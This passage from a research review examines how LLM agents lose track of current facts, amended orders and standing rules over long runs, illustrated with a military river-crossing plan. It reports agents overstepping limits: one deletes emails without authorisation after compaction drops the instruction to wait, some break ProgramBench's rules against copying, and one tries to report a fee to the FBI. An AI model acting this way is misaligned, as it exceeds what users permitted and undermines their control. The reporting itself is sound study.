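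The true figure may be lower than 5%. The two models that labelled the failures agreed on only 69% of them. Two people also labelled 12 failures from several tests, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed. One person labelled one case as drift and the other labelled three, while a model had labelled six. Some of the difference came from answers that gave a person's name instead of a date. The model labelled these as outdated facts, and both people labelled them as answers of the wrong form. Twelve cases are too few to correct the estimate, and Fan and colleagues present their rates as upper bounds.

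Drift was most common when an answer had to combine information from several sessions. It accounted for ten of the 14 failures on such questions, but only two of the eight on questions about a fact that had been updated. In one case a user mentioned a one-gallon fish tank in passing and later talked at length about two larger ones. When the user asked how many tanks there were, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", the model answered two instead of three. Fan and colleagues count such incomplete answers as drift too. A staff agent would make the same error if it listed the division's bridging equipment but left out an item that appeared in only one report.

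The share also varies between tasks. In MemoryArena, which tests agents on connected tasks, the label applied to 63.5% of failures in shopping and 19% in travel planning.

### A fact that lapses without anyone saying so

The patrol report about the flooded road to site B cancels nothing in the plan, but it makes several entries unreliable. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change in conversations between a user and an assistant. In one, a user cycles to work every day. Months later, the user reports breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover, without mentioning the bicycle. An assistant that then plans the week's commute should not suggest cycling.

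The test has 400 such pairs of observations, hidden among unrelated conversations that bring the total to as much as 150,000 tokens. Half of the pairs each concern a single fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the electricity and water in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as the broken leg does with the cycling. The flood both contradicts the assumption that the road is passable and undermines the departure time of the bridge trucks, which is a separate entry in the plan.

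Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each pair. For the flooded road, equivalent questions would be:

- **A direct question.** Is the road to site B still open?
- **A request that takes the old fact for granted.** Since the trucks are using the road to site B this evening, where should the military police stand?
- **A request that mentions neither fact but depends on the new one.** Write tonight's movement schedule.

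| Change and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct question | 92% | 76% | 35% |
| Same fact, request that takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Same fact, request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 39% | 29% |
| Different fact, direct question | 69% | 42% | 9% |
| Different fact, request that takes the old fact for granted | 14% | 3.5% | 2% |
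| Different fact, request that depends on the new fact | 55% | 23% | 17% |
| All questions | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine models. When asked directly, it usually recognised that a fact was out of date, but it was much less likely to object when a request assumed the fact still held. Staff who have missed a report write requests like this. An officer who has not heard about the flood will ask where to post the military police, and the agent may be the only one in the conversation with the patrol's report.

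The lowest scores may somewhat overstate the problem. A user who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan presumably knows about the broken leg, so an assistant that simply writes the plan has not necessarily done harm. Some of the inferences are also strained. In one pair, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model has to infer that the user has moved, though many people would suspect a holiday. A patrol's report of water on a road leaves less room for other explanations. Another Gemini model graded the answers, which might favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its grades agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time.

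The researchers also tested five memory systems, all running on the small model GPT-4o mini, to find where errors arise when an agent keeps notes. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8% overall. It found the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those wrong. When requests took the old fact for granted, 99% of the answers were wrong even though the new information was there. The problem began when LightMem stored the new observation. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated entry was among the three older notes it compared with the new one, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Its notes then held both versions, with nothing to show that the old one was superseded. An agent could likewise file the patrol's report correctly and leave the 1700 departure in force.

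### Requirements that are added, replaced and withdrawn

Commanders change tasks as well as facts, and so do users of software assistants. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test that turns 125 existing tasks with established graders into conversations. The tasks cover coding, school mathematics, database queries, function calls, describing tables in words, and summarising. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements over many turns, then asks for the result without restating the current requirements. An agent that receives fragmentary orders and no consolidated plan has to work out its current instructions in much the same way.

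The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. The three difficulty levels allow up to one, three or five replaced values for each requirement, and up to the same number of withdrawn requirements. The table compares the share of tasks that each model solved in full with its result when it got the final version in one message.

| Model | One message | Light load of changes | Medium load | Heavy load |
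|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

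Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74 of the 125 tasks from a single message and 23 under the heavy load. The scores in the first column are better than they look, because a model could realistically score no higher than about 0.66. Forty-two of the tasks are summaries or descriptions of tables, which almost never earn full marks.

In a larger pool of 627 tasks, which the researchers used to calibrate the load levels, the heavy load averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn requirements per task. That is modest by military standards. The river crossing, for example, has four amendments in three days, and each also changes several dependent entries.

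Long conversations are hard for models even when nothing changes, so the loss might come from length alone. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with the same number of turns in which the user stated all the requirements at the start and afterwards only confirmed that they still held. The model's average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for these conversations and 0.469 for the conversations with changes. These averages count partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the table. Extra turns therefore explain little of the loss overall. School mathematics was an exception. The model scored 0.952 there from a single message and 0.667 in the multi-turn conversations, with or without changes.

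Unlike the changing conversations, the control contains no superseded values and gives the complete task at once, so it does not isolate outdated requirements as the cause of the drop from 0.734 to 0.469. Some of the drop may come from having to assemble the task from pieces. An agent working from fragmentary orders has to assemble the task and also discard outdated values, so the combined loss is relevant to it, but a remedy aimed only at outdated values might recover less than the whole gap.

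The size of the gap is also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-122B under the medium load, the paper reports an average of 0.240 in its comparison of models and 0.367 in another experiment on the same 125 tasks. With that much variation between runs, the last column is not a reliable way to rank the eight models. But all eight showed a loss at every load level, and the smallest loss under the heavy load was 0.344.

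The researchers read through the models' work and found that models often dropped withdrawn requirements correctly. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common error was to accept a replacement value but put it in the wrong field. An agent keeping a staff's record would make the same error if it read the eight-hour building time in order 3 and entered it as the drive time to site B. A reviewer who checked only whether the new figure appeared in the record would miss the error.

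In another experiment, Qwen3.5-122B used software tools to carry out 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shop and travel services. Changing requirements lowered its average score from 0.697 to 0.594, but it scored 0.720 when the simulated user restated the final requirements at the end. The model fully solved 19% of tasks in all three conditions, so the effect is limited to partial credit for one model. The result still suggests that occasionally issuing a complete order instead of another amendment would help an agent as well as the units.

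### Reasoning before each action

Most current agents write out some reasoning before they act, which several of the experiments above did not allow. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how much this helps when the facts keep changing. Their agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to archive the unlocked log files and must never touch a locked one. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it flipped, but not whether that file is now locked.

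The agent can therefore work out the current lock only if it knows the previous one. Order 4 in the river crossing is similar because it lifts the postponement without giving a time. All the announcements and earlier commands stay in the prompt, so the agent always has enough information.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Keeping the reasoning from earlier steps in the prompt made little further difference in eight-step episodes, but in sixteen-step episodes it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

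These figures are weaker evidence about changing facts than they first appear, because the agent mostly had up-to-date information when it broke the rule. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 attempts on locked log files, and in 106 of them the lock had not changed since the agent last saw it stated.

In a separate test, the researchers took 75 moments at which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file had been locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 of the 75 cases when it didn't have its notes and in 31 when they were in the prompt. Reasoning at that moment lowered the 31 to 21. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned, it often checked the file's lock before doing anything else. A staff agent that is unsure of an entry could similarly ask whether it is still correct.

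All 21 remaining errors involved files that the background process had flipped before, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, the errors fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The labels had no clear effect when the model did not reason, and changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. Numbered and dated fragmentary orders already provide such labels, which would be worth keeping in the agent's notes.

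Giving the agent a correct record lowered its error rate but did not prevent violations. When the researchers inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command, Qwen3-8B's rate of attempts on locked files fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. (These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because here the researchers had the model continue 400 saved histories from the third step or later, always with the most probable next word.) The model also tried to move files more often when it had the table, and the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. Similarly, a staff agent could have a record that marks the road to site B as flooded and still send the trucks along it.

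The agent's reasoning strongly influenced its actions, even when the reasoning was wrong. Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, but never with its own reasoning. If an agent misreads an order while reasoning, a correct file of orders elsewhere in its context may not stop it from acting on the mistake.

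Reasoning doesn't always help. When Fan and colleagues turned it on for DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% on 50 LongMemEval questions that combine several sessions. With so few questions the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Reasoning may help a model work out a current value from a sequence of known changes more than it helps the model notice a fact mentioned only once. The file system has four files and a handful of events, all easy to see. A week of staff reports would test a model's ability to notice facts more than its ability to calculate.

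### Larger context windows and stronger models

A larger context window would remove one source of drift, because an agent could keep every order in view and avoid compaction. It would not remove the errors in most of these experiments, where the model could already see everything it needed. The conversations in StateMemBench are only about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long. Qwen2.5-7B answered 11 of the 74 questions that had an older version when its prompt held the entire list of 455 statements (about 7,000 tokens), and 19 when it held about four retrieved statements. GPT-5.4 could fit the full STALE histories in its context window and scored 15.7%. Errors might even increase if an agent used a larger window to hold more superseded orders.

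The evidence for using stronger models is better, though uneven. In STALE, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 22.4%. Qwen3.5 scored 14.6% with 9 billion parameters and 31.3% with 27 billion. GPT-5.4 Nano and the full GPT-5.4 were much closer, at 9.8% and 15.7%. In IntentFlux, the models that did best from a single message had no consistent advantage under the heavy load. Qwen3.6 Plus had the highest score in the first column and the second lowest in the last.

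None of the five papers tests the strongest models available in October 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in those models. When Chao and colleagues asked directly whether a fact still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time, so newer models may have little left to gain on such questions. The same model was right 14% of the time on requests that assumed a fact undermined by a change elsewhere, which leaves far more room for improvement.

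## Long runs: rewritten summaries, stored notes and simulated businesses

In the experiments described so far, models answered questions about a history that researchers had mostly written, and their answers rarely fed into later work. A staff agent's answer on Monday becomes part of what it reads on Tuesday, and over several days it will probably condense its history more than once. Longer runs show the effects this feedback can have, though most involve software work, puzzles or shopkeeping.

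Compaction can happen often. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents software and research tasks with time limits of six or ten hours. When the software compacted the history at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At 380,000 tokens, three of the models averaged between 0.7 and 2.0. Even at these lower rates, an agent working around the clock for four days would compact its history at least seven times, although one that spends hours waiting for reports would do so less often.

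### How each rewrite changes the text

Each new summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so it can't restore a detail that the previous one left out. In the river crossing, suppose the engineers report on the replacement bridging company on the evening of day 3, and the agent then compacts its history three times:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Engineers' report | The new company needs eight hours to build the bridge. The track through the wood may carry the bridge trucks. We will check it tomorrow. |
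| First summary | New bridging company, eight hours. Track through the wood may carry bridge trucks, engineers to check. |
| Second summary | Building time six to eight hours depending on company. Bridge trucks can use the track through the wood once checked. |
| Third summary | Building time about seven hours. Bridge trucks have a second route through the wood. |

No single step looks like a serious mistake, but by the third summary the agent has dropped the condition that engineers must check the track and changed "may carry" to "have a second route". It has also combined the old company's six hours and the new one's eight into a figure that nobody reported. Building would start at 2100 instead of 2000, and the bridge would be an hour late.

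Lam and colleagues call this semantic drift. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food, but after a few rewrites the note describes the user as loving very spicy food, and the agent suggests chicken wings with ghost pepper. They propose measuring drift by converting the memory and the original log into numerical representations of their meaning and comparing the two. That would probably miss the errors that matter most in a plan, because replacing 0400 with 1600 would barely change a record's representation.

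Two safeguards proposed by Lam and colleagues also fit a military plan poorly. One rejects any new note that contradicts a protected core fact, but an amending order is meant to contradict the earlier order. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering could stop an agent from accepting real changes. The other gives a note less weight the longer it has gone without being retrieved. After order 4, the crossing time in force is the oldest one on file, so this rule could give it too little weight.

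Text can drift even when a model isn't asked to shorten it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes an English news article that a small Llama model repeatedly translated into Thai and back, introducing new distortions along the way. Translation is meant to preserve everything, so pressure to shorten can't be the only cause of drift.

### Rules disappear before tasks do

In ProgramBench, one of the tests that Salle and colleagues used, an agent rebuilds a command-line program from scratch. It must not copy the original, use the internet or submit a version derived from the original program. These three rules appear only in the first message, so they survive a compaction only if the summary repeats them. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

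Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 and left out all three in 80% of its summaries. The GPT models also seem to account for most of the long chains of summaries, so the later averages may come from a different mix of models than the first. If so, a single agent loses its rules more slowly than the rise in the averages implies. The losses did not explain cheating in these runs either, because the agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first compaction.

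In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in a simulated 88-turn conversation and compacted it repeatedly. Of these rules, 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model then produced work that broke the forgotten rules, without indicating that anything was missing. The compression was severe, with the last summary about a thirtieth of the original length, and Zahn and Chana advocate their own storage method.

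Another of their tests gave a different result for facts. Claude condensed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long, then answered questions about them. It got 40% right, and for the other 60% it replied that it did not have the information. It never made up a value. So if an agent loses the building time for the bridge, it may report the gap when an officer asks. A missing rule is harder to notice because the agent simply does what is usual. If it loses an instruction to keep trucks off a certain road at night, it may schedule them on that road at night without any question coming up.

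A similar pattern appears in real work. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 coding sessions with agents. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A second model judging the same summaries put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions.

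An operation order contains many restrictions of this kind. The task of crossing at site B comes up in nearly everything the staff writes afterwards, but an instruction that no unit may pass a certain line before the division confirms may appear once and then not matter for two days.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what an agent does after losing such an instruction. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. A scripted message then prompted it to continue after compaction but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

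When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Wang and colleagues describe one case in which the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, so restoring the rule would not have restored the original task. A warning order is structured like the user's request. If a summary keeps the order's preparations but omits that the units are uncommitted, the agent could issue movement timings for an operation that nobody has ordered.

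The agent deleted nothing in most sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, and other models may be more careful. In wider tests, mostly with small models, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Summaries of shorter histories lost less, which is a reason to compact early, but that also means compacting more often. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which effect is stronger over a long session.

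### Guesses that become tasks

Summaries also add material that was not in the history. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that widely used agent systems give a model when it compacts a history. Of these, 21 call for decisions or next steps, so the summary mixes what happened with the model's proposals for what to do next. After compaction, the agent cannot reliably tell them apart.

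Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries of simulated tasks in everyday apps. They counted an entry as unsupported if neither a tool's output nor the previous summary established it.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |

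An unsupported summary entry isn't necessarily wrong. The next step in a plan, for example, is a proposal, so no tool output will contain it. Min and Chen also describe their figures as upper bounds. Still, of 35 failed runs that they examined, 29 failed through an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support, three contradicted the evidence, and four had support.

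The most common fault was a summary that changed the meaning of an instruction. For example, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a task to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Similarly, if a staff discusses falling back to site A, a summary could list the move as an open task.

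Every summary contained about four unsupported decisions or next steps, so successful runs must often follow them too. The count of 29 out of 35 therefore doesn't show that these entries cause most failures. Only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary, and the model replaced the rest with new ones, so deleting them once would not solve the problem.

### What an agent can recover from its files

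How much compaction harms an agent's work depends on what information remains available outside the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. Partway through a successful run, one of twelve recent models summarized the history in a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from that summary, limited to the number of steps the successful run had taken after that point. On average, it completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, completing 68.5%.

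Some of this loss probably comes from the limit on steps, which left no room for a slightly longer route. Cutting the history to a tenth is also harsh, particularly for the coding tasks, whose full histories averaged under 9,000 tokens and would normally need no compaction. The comparison between web research and coding is more informative. As the compaction came later in the run, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in web research but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in coding. A coding agent's progress is stored in the program files, while a research agent's findings exist only in the history. Late in a coding task, an agent with the files but no summary still succeeded 71.9% of the time.

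This also helps explain why compaction did little visible harm in most of Salle and colleagues' experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted the history early or late. When compaction came early, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on reproducing research papers, but its ProgramBench scores were roughly the same either way.

A staff agent falls somewhere between the coder and the researcher. It can reread written orders on file, but a spoken fragmentary order, an assumption mentioned in a meeting or the reason for choosing site B may exist only in its history.

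Keeping the originals on file also isn't enough if the agent doesn't use them well. In one version of the experiment, the software saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Salle and colleagues found no clear improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. With two runs per task, a single difference like this is weak evidence. Still, an agent has little reason to check the originals unless it suspects an error.

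Whether an agent revises old notes or writes new ones from the original material seems to matter more. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model wrote general lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, then tried the same puzzles again with those notes available. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes from every puzzle in one pass, but when it revised the notes after each puzzle, it solved only ten by the tenth round.

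The agents in another of their experiments could decide for themselves what to keep, revise or delete. Accuracy rose at first and then declined:

| Model | Without notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. These experiments tested general lessons, whereas an agent that keeps a plan records particular facts, so the size of the loss may not carry over. The comparison between the two ways of writing notes is more relevant, because it supports rebuilding the record from the file of orders instead of revising the previous version.

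Constant revision can also cause sudden losses of information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this context collapse. When a model had to rewrite all its notes at every step, it tended to condense them into a much shorter, less informative text once they grew long. This resembles document editing, where most of the damage came from a few bad rounds. A sharp drop in the number of entries would be easy to detect, unlike a single altered value, such as eight hours becoming seven.

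### Notes applied outside their scope

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model writing a lesson could leave out the conditions under which the lesson applied. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when agents apply notes outside their scope. Their test, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios. In each, an agent has a few notes about a user's private habits and a professional task that ends in one call to a software tool. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should set the validation step to "comprehensive", but the note about skimming may lead it to choose "quick".

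The researchers decided in advance which settings mattered in each scenario and which values were worse. They then measured the share of these settings that moved to a worse value than the agent had chosen without notes. This share was 0.05 to 0.12 across eight models with neutral notes, and 0.38 to 0.83 with notes about traits such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. The effect could be close to its maximum even when only a small part of the notes showed such a trait.

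These results are worst cases, because a model rewrote each scenario in up to four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as strong as possible. Some notes also echoed words in the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove these echoes, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on matching words, but everyday rates are probably lower than the headline figures.

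An agent could similarly carry a commander's guidance for one phase of an operation into the next. Suppose the commander says that speed matters more than security during the move to the river, and that columns should not wait for engineers to check every road. This guidance applies only until the columns reach the river. If the agent still applies it while planning the defence on the far bank, it may leave out reconnaissance or shorten the time for laying mines.

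The military case may be harder than MemDrift because the note comes from the right person and concerns the same units. A model has more reason to apply a commander's view on speed to the defence than to apply a taste for skimming novels to a catalogue. But guidance usually names the phase it applies to, and the agent can record the phase with it. That may not be enough, because in MemDrift's main test the models applied private notes to work even though each note stated its context in full.

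Memory software can also remove the context. Dabas and colleagues tested three common memory systems and found that they often stored a preference as a general directive, without the situation it came from. In a military plan, "accept risk for speed during the approach" would become "the commander prefers speed". A later search for the commander's views on speed would return that note in any phase.

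### Businesses that run for months

In these experiments, most changes to the agent's surroundings come from its own actions. Business simulations add customers who buy and suppliers who reply, so a stock record goes out of date unless the agent updates it.

The first widely known simulated business test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), came from Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. An agent runs one simulated vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages, ordering goods, restocking the machine, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some runs made a good profit, but every model failed in some runs. The failures typically began when the agent misread the state of the business, for example by treating an order as delivered before it arrived. The agent then got stuck in irrelevant activity or abandoned the business.

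In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the fee to the FBI as a crime. The first mistake was small, but the agent interpreted later evidence to fit it. A staff agent could easily make the same kind of mistake by treating a scheduled movement as one that had happened. If the bridge trucks are scheduled to be at site B at 1900 on day 4, only a report from the trucks can confirm that they are there.

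Sales generally stalled well after the agent's context window had filled up, so Backlund and Petersson concluded that filling it did not directly cause the breakdowns. A gradual loss of information after that point could still have contributed. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents may make such mistakes much less often.

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window. The shop lost money. When an employee questioned a discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all the customers, the agent announced that it would end its discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A military staff would recognise the problem of a decision that does not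 last, but we can't tell from a single shop whether the agent lost track of its decision or gave in to customers who asked for discounts.

Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year with suppliers who try to exploit the agent (Vending-Bench 2), and to several agents running competing vending machines. But the final balance is a poor measure of state drift, because an agent that sets good prices may earn well even if its stock list is wrong.

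Two simulations come closer to a staff's problem in some respects. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent supplies 20 vending sites from a shared warehouse and has to pay for a visit before it can do anything at a site. A staff has a similar problem with distant units, since acting on a wrong entry wastes a journey. In *Vending-Bench*, a language model wrote the suppliers' replies, so the same agent could face different conditions in each run. To make runs more repeatable, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) uses fixed rules for customer demand and suppliers' decisions, and a language model only words the conversation. A test with amending orders would need similar control, so that every agent receives the same orders and reports.

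### From the shop to the staff

Sustainment is the part of a military staff's work that most resembles running a shop. Logistics officers order fuel and ammunition, estimate consumption and track deliveries that may be late. An agent that mistakes an expected delivery for a completed one would make the same error in either job, and testing it in a simulated business could reveal the error cheaply.

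A simulated shop shows much less about whether an agent diverges from its orders. The owner sets a goal at the start, usually to make money, and then leaves the agent alone. Nobody changes one price limit and leaves the others in force, or withdraws yesterday's instruction without restating the one before it. Salle and colleagues see the same gap in current tests of compaction, and suggest testing with sessions in which the user's instructions change over time and the agent can't recover them from its files.

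The simulated businesses also have no enemy. Exploitative suppliers and rival machines introduce some opposition, but they compete for money. A military enemy tries to hide its movements, cut communications and destroy the units that send reports, so silence from a patrol may mean that nothing has changed or that the patrol is in trouble. In most simulated markets, missing information does not have this double meaning.

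Mistakes are also easier to recover from in a shop. Daily sales give the agent evidence about whether its prices and stock are right, and a bad week need not ruin the year. A brigade may get no comparable evidence about how long its bridge takes to build until the trucks reach the river, when an error could leave several thousand soldiers waiting on the bank in daylight.

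## Experiments with agents that keep an explicit record of what is current

Most of the agents described so far had to work out what was current from a history that also contained outdated information. Several research groups have instead had the agent, or the software around it, keep a separate record of what is current. These records usually improve accuracy, but accuracy often stays low, and researchers can't always show that the record itself caused the gain.

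### Withdrawing entries and flagging the ones that depend on them

Fan and colleagues built a system called StateMem alongside their test, StateMemBench. After each turn of a conversation, a language model reads the new turn and a list of active entries, then proposes changes to the list. Every entry has an identifier, a sentence of content, a priority (binding or preferred), the turn and speaker it came from, and links to the entries it depends on.

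When a new statement replaces an old entry, the software marks the old one as superseded and keeps it on file for auditing, but no longer shows it to the model. Ordinary code then follows the links between entries and flags every entry that depends on the superseded one for rechecking. When a question arrives, the model gets the active entries with their flags, and an instruction to ignore any flagged figure and work it out again from current inputs.

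In the river crossing, the record might look like this once order 3 has replaced the bridging company:

| ID | Entry | Source | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross at site A | Day 1 order | | Superseded |
| 2 | Cross at site B | Order 1 | | Active |
| 3 | Cross at 0400, day 5 | Day 1 order | | Superseded |
| 4 | Cross at 1600, day 5 | Order 2 | | Active |
| 5 | Old bridging company, 6 hours to build | Day 1 order | | Superseded |
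| 6 | New bridging company, 8 hours to build | Order 3; engineers | | Active |
| 7 | Building starts at 1000, day 5 | Worked out | 4, 5 | Recheck |
| 8 | Bridge trucks leave at 0700, day 5 | Worked out | 2, 7 | Recheck |
| 9 | Main column leaves at 1300, day 5 | Worked out | 2, 4 | Active |

If asked when the trucks leave, the model would subtract eight hours from 1600 to get 0800, when building starts, then subtract the three-hour drive to get 0500. Both times are right, and the main column's departure correctly stays at 1300.

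Under this design, the model that writes the updates can't see the time that order 4 restores, because the software has hidden entry 3. *Ground Truth First* (2026) suggests writing the earlier value into the sentence that replaces it. Entry 4 would then read "cross at 1600, postponed from 0400 by order 2". On questions about past values, this method got 79 of 81 right, compared with 72 when the model saw the old versions as separate dated entries. Separate entries put outdated values back in front of the model that answers. With the earlier time in entry 4, the agent could restore 0400 and leave entry 6 unchanged.

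Fan and colleagues removed parts of StateMem to see what each contributed. The scores are the share of correct answers on all 322 questions.

| Version | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no record | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entries only | 0.174 | 0.155 |
| Entries, with superseded ones withdrawn | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| Full system without the instruction to recompute | 0.301 | 0.208 |
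| Full system without dependency flags | 0.373 | 0.222 |
| Full system | 0.363 | 0.233 |

Turning the conversation into entries did little by itself. DeepSeek's largest single gain came from withdrawing superseded entries, which helped the weaker Qwen model much less.

The dependency flags have no clear overall effect. DeepSeek answered 117 questions correctly with them and 120 without, each in a single run. But in the longer conversations, the flags lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on questions where the earlier value still held. A flag means only that some input has changed, yet the prompt describes the flagged number as now wrong, so the model is instructed to replace it even if it is still right.

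An incorrect link between entries would have this effect in a military plan. Suppose the day 1 order says the company will have the bridge ready for 0400, and the model records the crossing time as depending on the company. If order 3 arrived while the crossing was still set for 0400, the code would flag the crossing time. The model might then add eight hours to the old 2200 start and report a crossing at 0600, which nobody ordered. Only some entries in a plan follow from others, and no staff calculation may change the crossing time set by the division. A record could protect such entries from recalculation.

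Even the full system got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong, and DeepSeek still gave the trap answer to 49% of them. Fan and colleagues call their margins an upper bound because they built the traps from the same set of shortcuts that StateMem is designed to resist. On LongMemEval, whose questions they did not write, DeepSeek scored 0.656 with StateMem and 0.666 when it read the whole conversation. StateMem did much better on questions about time (0.624 against 0.391) and much worse on questions about what the assistant itself had said earlier (0.607 against 1.000). Because a record holds only what the model selected, a staff that relied on one could keep the right crossing site but lose the reason for choosing it.

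### Tracing one value through the original text

Fan and colleagues also tried the same idea without a stored record. They gave the model the full transcript, the question, and the notes an existing memory system had retrieved. In a single call, the model first wrote a trace of at most 250 words, listing in order every turn that set or changed the values relevant to the question and ending with the current value of each. It then answered under four rules: later statements replace earlier ones, standing rules outrank past one-off cases, derived values must be recomputed, and a fact holds until something replaces it or it expires.

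The trace would show that the day 1 order set the crossing time at 0400, order 2 postponed it to 1600, and order 4 lifted the postponement, so the current time is 0400. The gap in StateMem doesn't arise, because the model has every order in its input.

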